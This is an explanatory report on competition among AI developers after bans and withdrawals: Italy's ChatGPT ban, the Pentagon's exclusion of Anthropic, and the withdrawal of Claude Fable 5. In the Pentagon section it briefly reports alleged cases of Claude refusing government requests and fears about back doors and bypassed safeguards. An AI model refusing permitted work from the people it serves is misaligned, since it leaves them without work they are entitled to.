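Several studies used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of releasing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. But such releases were rare, with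 an average daily chance of only 2.4%, and three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

A later version of the paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), replaced that result. It covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. In this data, the ban had no consistent effect on the overall output of experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days of the ban, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

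By contrast, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4%, using data on 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal. The study followed programmers for 16 weeks, including the whole ban, whereas the later version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's study covered only four working days on each side of the ban's start. The longer period is better suited to software projects that take weeks, but it leaves more time for other events to affect one country and not another.

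None of these studies measured how many customers ChatGPT's rivals gained. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Claude and Google's Bard chatbot, both only a few weeks old, remained accessible, and that the ban did not affect GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Bonabi and colleagues conclude from their checks that switching to other models is unlikely to have changed their results much. If many programmers had moved to an equally good product, their output should not have fallen, so the 6.4% drop suggests the alternatives were worse or many people did not use them.

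A study of financial analysts comes a little closer to measuring diversion. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, used software that detects AI-written text and found that Italian analysts used less AI during the ban and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. At least some of them apparently went without AI instead of switching to a rival, like the customers in the worked example who buy nothing. An earlier paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), reported that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse than those of less exposed companies. That figure reflects losses to companies that might use AI and doesn't measure the effect on the developers that sell it.

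Other Italians kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found more searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, and more use of Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to a site. A product that people can still reach this way loses fewer customers than one would expect from the ban. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) report in *Where there's a will there's a way* that scientists used ChatGPT more in countries without legal access to it than in countries with access. These groups of countries differ in many other ways, so the lack of legal access may not explain the higher use, but it clearly did not stop scientists from using ChatGPT.

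The Italian case is also a poor guide to 2026 because ChatGPT had little competition in 2023. ChatGPT still accounted for more than 90% of searches for major language models between June 2023 and June 2024, according to Bao and colleagues. Customers who lose a leading model now can choose from several others of similar quality.

### Other removals before 2026

Australia banned DeepSeek from government systems in February 2025, and the Czech Republic introduced a similar restriction that July. Taboga describes both bans but does not measure whether other developers gained. The bans covered only government work, which may have been a small part of DeepSeek's business. DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so people outside government could run them without using the company's service.

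In July 2024, OpenAI itself withdrew from China by blocking access to the service that companies use to build its models into their own products. Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Baidu, offered free use or help with switching to attract its customers. The offers show that these rivals expected to gain, but not how many customers they won. OpenAI had never officially offered the service in China, so its customers there were already willing to get around restrictions.

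A banned product's users may turn to services other than its nearest legal rival, as some did after China banned Instagram in 2014. According to the political scientists Hobbs and Roberts, whose work Kreitmeir and Raschky cite, the sudden ban led many Chinese users to get tools for evading censorship. Some then used these tools to join Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked years earlier. Twitter, a rival of Instagram, therefore gained users even though it was banned too. Facebook owned Instagram, so the company lost users on one service and gained some on another.

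### When a rival arrives instead

Removing a competitor is the reverse of adding one, so investors' reactions to a new competitor may hint at who would gain if it disappeared. Taboga compared share prices around the releases of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, both close to the best of their time. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures contracts on cryptocurrency exchanges, which few people trade and which are less reliable than share prices.

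| Change in price | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |

R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek claimed to have trained it very cheaply. Investors concluded that the industry would need fewer chips, so Nvidia lost the most. Kimi K3 cost much more, at $15, and gave investors no similar reason to expect lower demand for chips. It mainly added another supplier of models, and the heaviest losses fell on Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Alibaba and Tencent also develop AI models,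 but they have many other sources of income and lost less than 2%.

These are raw price changes, and Taboga warns against treating them as effects of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods. In July 2026, investors were also reassessing chip companies generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Investors' expectations can also be wrong. Nvidia's share price fell after R1's release, but its quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion over the following year because cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

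If Taboga's explanation is right, the companies that gain most from a developer's removal should be those that sell similar models and little else. Relative to its size, OpenAI would then have more to gain than Google from the removal of Anthropic. But removing a model does not exactly reverse the effects of its arrival. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, its use on OpenRouter rose sharply, but Fradkin found no matching fall in the use of comparable models. Google had apparently attracted new use without taking it from rivals. If a government had then removed the model, much of that use might have disappeared instead of moving to a competitor.

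## Did rivals gain when the Pentagon excluded Anthropic?

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the time the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in early 2026, so it was well placed to take over military work. OpenAI did not gain among ordinary businesses, where Anthropic won customers faster in the two months after the ban and overtook OpenAI in April. But Anthropic's growth had already sped up before the ban, so the ban may have had little to do with these gains.

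### How a contract dispute became a ban

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic later told a court that it had agreed to drop all its restrictions except two. It would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision.

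By then the military was relying on Claude for sensitive work. It reportedly used the model in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million.

The talks collapsed in February. On the 27th, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the declaration required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Read literally, that covered any company that sold to the military,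 even if it used Claude only for unrelated work.

Hegseth followed this with formal notices under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law behind the designation | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin blocked it temporarily on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713, on federal purchasing | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. | The judges upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September |

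The surviving designation is narrower than what Hegseth first announced. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to reconsider. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, so Anthropic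 was still excluded from military work.

### The arguments on each side

The government argued mainly that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and said it would not let a private supplier dictate operations. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He considered this a risk to the supply chain because many Pentagon suppliers develop weapons and could not use Anthropic's product for that work. The uses he named are different from, and broader than, the two that Anthropic says it insisted on excluding.

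The government also argued that it couldn't rely on a model whose developer might change its behavior. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and in theory it could send the military an updated version that refused more. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version after delivery. The appeals court still thought Anthropic's control over training and updates was enough to justify the designation. The court also cited cases in which Claude supposedly refused government requests, although Anthropic later fixed those problems.

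The two judges in the majority said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports.

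Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe, and argued that the government was punishing it for saying so in public. In the California case, Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but found that the wider measures were illegal retaliation. In an internal memo, the Pentagon had raised Anthropic's risk level because of its statements to the press. Days before the designation, Hegseth had also proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought the company might sabotage that technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin found no evidence of a back door into Claude and considered it no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect.

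The two rulings apply different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon could therefore have had a lawful reason to exclude Anthropic under one law and still have punished it unlawfully under the other.

### Who took the military work?

Among Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI has the clearest claim to have gained. It is unclear how much its agreement is worth or how the rest of Anthropic's military work was divided, but the contract at stake was small for companies of this size. OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Even if it had taken over Anthropic's whole contract and received the full $200 million in one year, that would have added about 0.6% to its revenue.

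Anthropic's own figures also suggest a small market. Its share prospectus said that government agency contracts provided less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. At that rate, agencies would have provided less than $163 million of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The percentage might have been higher without the ban. It also counts only sales to agencies, and a large contractor that had to stop using Claude in its military work might have moved more money to a rival than the Pentagon did.

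The military did not switch to rivals all at once. Trump had given agencies six months to phase Claude out, and the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When asked in November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, Michael said it was not doing so for "war activities", for its supply chain or for anything Anthropic refused to do, which does not rule out other uses.

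Some of Anthropic's products had no obvious replacement. In May, Michael described Mythos, a model especially good at finding and fixing security flaws, as a separate national security matter that the whole government was handling. The government was still discussing a possible collaboration on Mythos while it defended the ban in court. Rivals gain little from a ban if the customer keeps looking for ways to use the banned company's best product.

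Besides money, military work may have given OpenAI experience with classified systems and a better chance at later contracts. But those benefits would take years to appear in its revenue, and the Pentagon, which had just dropped Anthropic over Anthropic's terms, could drop OpenAI too.

### What businesses did

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays companies' bills, records the share of firms paying each developer. This is the best monthly evidence on the commercial market. The figures below are as Ramp first published them.

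| Month | Firms paying Anthropic | Firms paying OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% |
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% or 35.4% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |

The October figures are from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and the December and January figures are from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026).

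OpenAI's February share is uncertain because Ramp's reports imply different numbers. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* put the fall from January at 1.5%, which gives a February share of 34.4% if Ramp meant percentage points, as it usually does. A month later, Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* put the February gap between OpenAI and Anthropic at 11 points, which gives 35.4%. OpenAI's share then either rose by 0.8 points in March or fell by 0.2. Either way, it changed little in the first month after the ban. It did not fall sharply until April, when OpenAI lost 2.9 points and Anthropic took the lead, as Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reported.

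These figures can't be compared directly with later ones because Ramp changed its method in June, as it announced in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026). The revised series is higher throughout. For October 2025, it shows 16.6% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI. For May 2026, *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) gives 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI. Much of the difference of more than six points between Anthropic's 34.4% for April in the old series and its 41% for May in the revised one comes from the new method.

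Ramp's customers, which include more than 70,000 American firms, also lean toward technology companies and leave out many large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers. Ramp's data probably misses the biggest defense contractors, which had the most reason to drop Claude. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that the index does not capture employees' use of free AI tools or AI features inside other software.

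Even if Ramp's data include smaller contractors, the effect of their leaving Anthropic could be too small to see in the average. Suppose 3% of Ramp's firms did military work, a third of those paid Anthropic, and all of that third stopped in March. The ban would have lowered Anthropic's share by one percentage point in a month when the share rose by more than six overall. To find that loss, researchers would have to compare contractors with similar firms that did no military work.

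### How much growth would have come anyway?

Anthropic's share had been rising for a long time. It was just under 8% in April 2025, when OpenAI's was about 32%, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. Growth accelerated in early 2026, when Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points in January and 4.9 in February, a record at the time.

Trump and Hegseth acted on February 27, so the February gain belongs to the prior trend, although the dispute was already public that month and may have brought some attention. The size of the ban's apparent effect depends on how one projects this trend into March and April.

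| Assumption about growth without the ban | Anthropic's expected share in April | Actual share of 34.4% compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points a month, its average from October to January | 27.9% | 6.5 points higher |
| 4.9 points a month, as in February | 34.2% | 0.2 points higher |
| 25% a month, as in February | 38.2% | 3.8 points lower |

On the first assumption, the dispute helped Anthropic a great deal. On the second, it made almost no difference, and on the third, Anthropic did worse than expected. The first is hard to defend because it requires February's record gain to be a fluke, and the third because market share can't keep growing by a quarter every month. The second is the most reasonable, but it is based on a single month.

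None of these projections supports the idea that OpenAI made a net gain in customers from the ban. OpenAI's share was lower in April than in any earlier month in the table. The ban could still have sent it some customers while other firms left for unrelated reasons, but too few to show up in its share.

### Did Anthropic's new customers leave OpenAI?

In January, about 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The two companies lost customers at nearly the same rate, around 4% a month. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that firms were adding Anthropic as a second supplier rather than replacing OpenAI.

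By May the pattern had changed. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 52% of firms that paid either company paid both. If that percentage describes April, it can be used to calculate how customers were split between the companies.

| Firms that pay | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI | about 20% | about 9% |
| Both | about 16% | about 23% |
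| Only Anthropic | about 4% | about 12% |

The number of firms paying only OpenAI fell by more than half, probably mostly because those firms started paying Anthropic as well. The number paying only Anthropic tripled. Some of these were buying AI for the first time, since the share of firms paying for any AI product rose by 2.8 percentage points in March. In April, that share rose by only 0.2 points, while Anthropic's share rose by 3.8 and OpenAI's fell by 2.9, so some firms had probably begun to replace OpenAI with Anthropic.

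Ramp also reported in May that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier, which seems to conflict with its January finding that firms were not switching. The later figure may include firms that moved some work to Anthropic but kept their other supplier, or switching may have become more common in the spring.

### The reaction of consumers

Consumers quickly pushed Claude to the top of the American app download charts, according to Axios' *Tech companies aren't slowing relationships with Anthropic*. The singer Katy Perry announced she had switched to Claude, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, said he had started using it. Ramp linked both announcements to a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

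The download chart is good evidence of publicity, but it doesn't show how many people deleted ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of lasting harm to OpenAI. Late in 2026, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If five million people had permanently left in protest, that would be about 0.4% of the total, far too few to notice in a product that was still growing.

The consumer reaction could also have reached businesses through their employees. Someone who tried Claude at home in March might have asked for it at work in April. Ramp's data can't show whether this happened, but if it did, publicity would have affected businesses more slowly and for longer than it affected downloads.

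### Why Anthropic grew

Anthropic's coding tools are the best explanation for its long rise. Okta, which makes software for managing employees' logins, traces the new growth in business AI to the spring of 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, quickly became popular. In Okta's data, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business accounts in March 2026 and in monthly users in April, so the change was not limited to Ramp's customers.

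The pattern across industries fits this explanation too. In March, 63% of Ramp's firms in the information sector, which includes software, paid Anthropic and 54% paid OpenAI. Anthropic also led in finance and professional services, but OpenAI still led in every other sector. Software firms would not obviously have the most sympathy for Anthropic's position on weapons and surveillance, though their employees may follow AI news more closely than most.

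Kharazian doubted that product quality fully explained Anthropic's popularity. OpenAI's competing tool, Codex, was cheaper and in his view about as good, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. He suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that choosing it was partly a matter of identity. But he was explaining figures for February, which was almost over when the ban and the backlash against OpenAI began. That month, Anthropic was already winning about 70% of the firms that were buying AI for the first time and choosing between the two companies.

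If a backlash had driven businesses away from OpenAI, they should have started leaving in March, and few did. The fall in April might reflect customers who waited for a subscription to run out, or equally, firms that had tried both products and decided to keep only Claude. By September, OpenAI's share in Ramp's revised series was back at 40.6%, the same as in October 2025, according to Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*.

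Publicity may explain part of the gain in March. Anthropic gained 6.3 points that month, 1.4 more than in February, then 3.8 in April, which is roughly the pattern a short burst of attention would produce. The extra 1.4 points are a plausible but very rough guess at the size of the effect. Anthropic also had frequent outages in the spring and limited how much customers could use Claude, so its growth might have slowed in April even if publicity had played no part.

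The appeals court's ruling in September provides a second test. It confirmed the ban on military work but drew no comparable sympathy from consumers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October, the first full month after the ruling, Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points to 44.8% while OpenAI's did not change. SpaceXAI gained fastest that month, rising 2.2 points to 6.3%, but this was much more likely due to the popularity of its new Grok Bot agent than to the ruling.

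### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic said the exclusion had cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul, which cites Al Jazeera and Reuters. The company made this estimate while it was suing the government. No court has confirmed the amount, although Lin found that Anthropic was suffering irreparable harm when she blocked the first designation in March. In its prospectus, the company told investors only that it "may experience material revenue losses".

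Anthropic's total revenue shows no sign of such losses. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than $11.5 billion of it in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the ban. That was more than double its first-quarter revenue. In the weeks after the designation, several Fortune 500 companies told Axios that they were not changing their contracts with Anthropic, and a Google vice-president said he had no plans to change Google's partnership with the company. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe pointed out that customers would find it hard to remove Claude because they had built it into their software.

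The ban could have reduced Anthropic's revenue even though the company grew fast. If the ban had cost it $1 billion in the second quarter, revenue would have grown by about 160% without it instead of 140%, and nobody outside the company could have told the difference.

A shortage of computing power may have made Anthropic's losses smaller than the value of the canceled contracts. In early 2026, Anthropic was turning customers away because it lacked the computing power to serve them all. If a military contractor stopped using Claude, Anthropic could sell the same computing power to someone who had been waiting. OpenAI may have gained more from the customers Anthropic could not serve than from those the Pentagon told to leave. The shortage should have protected Anthropic less after it rented more computing power from SpaceX in the spring.

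On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael repeated on television that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk. The shares were at about $87.63 before the market opened, almost 10% below the previous day's close. But they had already fallen from a high of $115.10 to $97.17 on the first day, so his remarks can't explain the whole decline and may explain none of it.

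Kharazian argued in the spring that businesses had "shrugged off" the designation and that this made the government's threat less credible. That conclusion is too broad, because most of Ramp's firms probably did no military work and so had little to lose by paying Anthropic, and because Lin blocked one of the two designations 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. The large defense contractors' response is better evidence of how seriously companies take such a threat, and they are still banned from using Claude in military work.

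## Did rivals gain when Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn for 18 days?

OpenAI probably won some expensive work from Anthropic while Fable 5 was off the market, but it seems to have lost the extra market share in July. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 gained much more use than OpenAI did, but Fable's absence probably explains little of that gain, which began when GLM-5.2 was released, four days after Fable was withdrawn. Many Fable users went back to another Anthropic model.

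### How a rule about foreigners removed the model for everyone

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organizations for defending computer systems. On the evening of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

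The order treated giving a foreigner access as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic would need a license each time, "until further notice", according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

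Officials feared that users could bypass the models' safeguards and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to these concerns.

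Anthropic replied that the government had found only a narrow weakness, and that other companies' public models could do the same things. It said recalling models for such weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases in the industry. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

The order's legal basis was also in doubt. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), notes that the Commerce Department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

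### A cleaner test than the Pentagon ban, but a narrower one

The Pentagon's ban was gradual and mainly affected military work, whereas Fable disappeared for every customer within hours on a known date. Its return, also on a known date, provides a second test. If rivals gained because Fable was missing, they should have lost at least some of that gain when it came back.

But the government removed only one model, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic kept selling Opus 4.8, its next most capable public model, and all its older models. Customers had adopted Fable quickly. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports that in Fable's first four days, the company's gateway, which routes requests to AI models, sent it 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Few customers could have built products around Fable in that time, so going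 back to Opus took little effort.

Fable's short time on sale also makes monthly comparisons hard to interpret. The model was not on sale in May, so any fall in Anthropic's share between May and June can't be explained by the loss of existing Fable sales.

### Back to Opus

The most detailed evidence on individual users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), which followed 297 programmers who had used Fable during its first three days. The study looked at their pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) on GitHub. Claude Code can add a line naming the model that helped write the change.

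| Period | Claude-assisted pull requests naming Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Fable on sale in June | 82.3% |
| Fable withdrawn | 0.9% |
| Fable back, 2 to 15 July | 26.9% |

While Fable was withdrawn, 74.6% of these pull requests named Opus 4.8. This figure covers only work done with Claude, so it does not measure how much work moved to rivals. If a programmer moved half of their work to OpenAI's Codex and did the rest with Opus, these percentages would not show the move.

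Hua's other results suggest that most of these programmers had little need of a rival. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release and 5.0 while it was withdrawn, including those made without Claude. The share of pull requests merged into a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable was available, a difference that was not statistically significant. But this share had little room to rise, because it was already above 90% and programmers nearly always approved their own changes. Fable might have saved them time or improved their code without changing the share merged.

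### OpenAI's gain in June

Vercel's monthly figures show how Anthropic, OpenAI and open-weight developers fared on its gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026) gives the figures for April and May, and its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives those for July.

| Share of Vercel's gateway | April | May | June | July |
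|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, spending | 61% | 65% | 61% | 65% |
| Anthropic, tokens | 26% | 32% | 32% | 30% |
| OpenAI, spending | 12% | 13.3% | 16.1% | about 13.5% |
| OpenAI, tokens | about 13% | 12.5% | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Open-weight developers, spending | under 4% | under 4% | under 4% | 8.6% |

Vercel did not publish OpenAI's share of spending for July, but its other figures imply a share of about 13.5%. Total tokens grew by 59% that month, OpenAI's share of tokens rose from 10.3% to 12.8%, and the average price of an OpenAI token fell to 58% of its June level. Spending on OpenAI tokens therefore grew by about 15%, while total spending grew by 37%.

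Anthropic's market share fell in June, but its sales on the gateway still rose by about 19% because total spending there grew by 27%. OpenAI's sales rose by about 54%, although it processed only about 6% more tokens, so its customers were sending it more expensive work or using more expensive models for the same work. One would expect this if some of them were looking for a substitute for Fable, but June's totals also include 11 days before the order.

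OpenAI's share of gateway spending rose in June, when Fable was unavailable for most of the month, and fell when Fable returned. This is the best evidence that OpenAI gained from the withdrawal, and it allows a rough estimate of how much of Fable's lost sales went to OpenAI. Fable took 13.2% of gateway spending in July. If it would have taken the same share during the 18 days it was withdrawn, Anthropic lost Fable sales worth about 8% of June's total spending. OpenAI's share was 2.8 points higher in June than in May. If Fable's absence explains all of this increase, about 35% of the lost sales went to OpenAI. But OpenAI's share had already risen by about one point in May. If it would have risen by another point in June anyway, the estimate falls to a little over 20%.

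However, OpenAI's share of spending could have fallen in July even if no customer had gone back to Fable. About 85% of the tokens OpenAI added that month came from GPT-5-nano, its cheapest GPT-5 model, which lowered OpenAI's average price. Open-weight developers also more than doubled their share of spending.

Vercel's customers can change models by editing one line of code. Switching is harder in the wider market, so a smaller share of usage there probably moved to rivals.

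### A bigger swing in a smaller sample

Slash, a payments company with more than 10,000 business customers, recorded a much larger swing. In its card data, OpenAI's share of spending on AI platforms fell from 49.9% in June to 30.0% in July, while Anthropic's rose from 47.6% to 67.9%, according to Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026).

The shift is in the same direction as in Vercel's data, but Fable's withdrawal is unlikely to have caused a 20-point swing. Customers had begun moving toward OpenAI before the order. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) found that the share of heavy AI users spending significant amounts on both OpenAI and Anthropic was zero in April, 9% in May and 23% in June. OpenAI's dollar sales also didn't fall when Fable returned. Slash's index of total AI spending more than doubled in July, so OpenAI's sales rose about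 25% even as its share dropped.

Slash warns that a few large bills can move its results. Its sample of heavy users may also be tiny. It reports that 53.8% of them used only Anthropic in July, 30.8% used only OpenAI and 15.4% used both, which matches 13 companies split 7, 4 and 2.

### Did GLM-5.2 take Anthropic's customers?

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses OpenRouter's daily data, argues that GLM took most of the market share that Anthropic lost. The next table converts the post's weekly percentages into tokens, counting only text that customers sent to the models.

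| Trillions of tokens on OpenRouter | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| MiniMax | 2.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| All developers | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic's share fell 3.1 points, from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last week of June. But the release week includes the rush to try Fable. Compared with the week before the release, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and use of its models grew by more than a fifth.

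Much of that decline was probably already under way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together lost 3.6 percentage points of share over the three weeks. If the prior trend in Taboga's figures, described earlier, had continued, the leading American developers would have lost about 4.5 points in that time. The two sources don't cover exactly the same companies, but there is no sign in them that the order sped up the decline. Chinese open-source developers already accounted for more than half of OpenRouter's use in June, up from about 2% in mid-2025, according to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026).

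Daily use of Zhipu's GLM models on OpenRouter, which is more informative than the weekly totals, fell after the order and recovered only when Zhipu released GLM-5.2. This suggests that customers were not turning to GLM because Fable was gone, since use should then have risen at once. Before the order, the older GLM-5.1 handled about 63 billion tokens a day. It handled 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. On Tuesday, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2, the two models together handled 262 billion, and on Wednesday they handled 600 billion.

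Former Fable users may have thought GLM-5.1 too weak and waited for something better, but GLM-5.2 would have attracted customers even without Fable's withdrawal. It ranked second to Opus 4.8 on three tests of long programming tasks, according to *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model*, and cost about a fifth as much, according to Vercel.

It also seems to have competed more with other Chinese models than with Claude. Between the second and fourth weeks of June, MiniMax lost 4.3 percentage points of market share on OpenRouter, more than Anthropic did. Stock prices after Kimi K3's release a month later suggested the same pattern.

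On Vercel's gateway, GLM-5.2's daily use grew about fiftyfold between its release and the end of June, mainly because a new model starts from almost nothing. All the open-weight developers together still took less than 4% of spending that month, so they can't have captured much of what customers would have spent on Fable. Their share rose to 8.6% only in July, when Fable was back on sale. Zhipu and Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 on 16 July, accounted for more than 90% of that growth.

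### OpenAI's new model arrives

OpenAI could not take full advantage of Fable's absence because its new models, the GPT-5.6 family, were not yet on general sale. On 26 June it released them only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, noted that OpenAI's new model was still under some restriction on 5 July, four days after Fable returned.

By 12 July, OpenAI's subscribers were using GPT-5.6 Sol, the top model in its family. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, considered it clearly in the same class as Fable. Fable came out about a month before customers could widely use a comparable OpenAI model, but it was offline for more than half of that time, so Anthropic lost much of its lead. OpenAI gained even if no Fable customer switched to it in June, because fewer businesses had got used to Fable by the time Sol arrived. The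 government's restrictions on GPT-5.6 helped Anthropic, however, by giving Fable a little more time without a close competitor.

Willison thought OpenAI was winning users because subscribers didn't know how long they could keep using Fable. That uncertainty came partly from Anthropic, which was short of computing power. When Fable returned, Anthropic let subscribers use up to half their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. It then postponed the deadline to 12 July and then to 19 July. OpenAI temporarily removed one of its usage limits and reported six million active users of Codex and a related product, ChatGPT Work.

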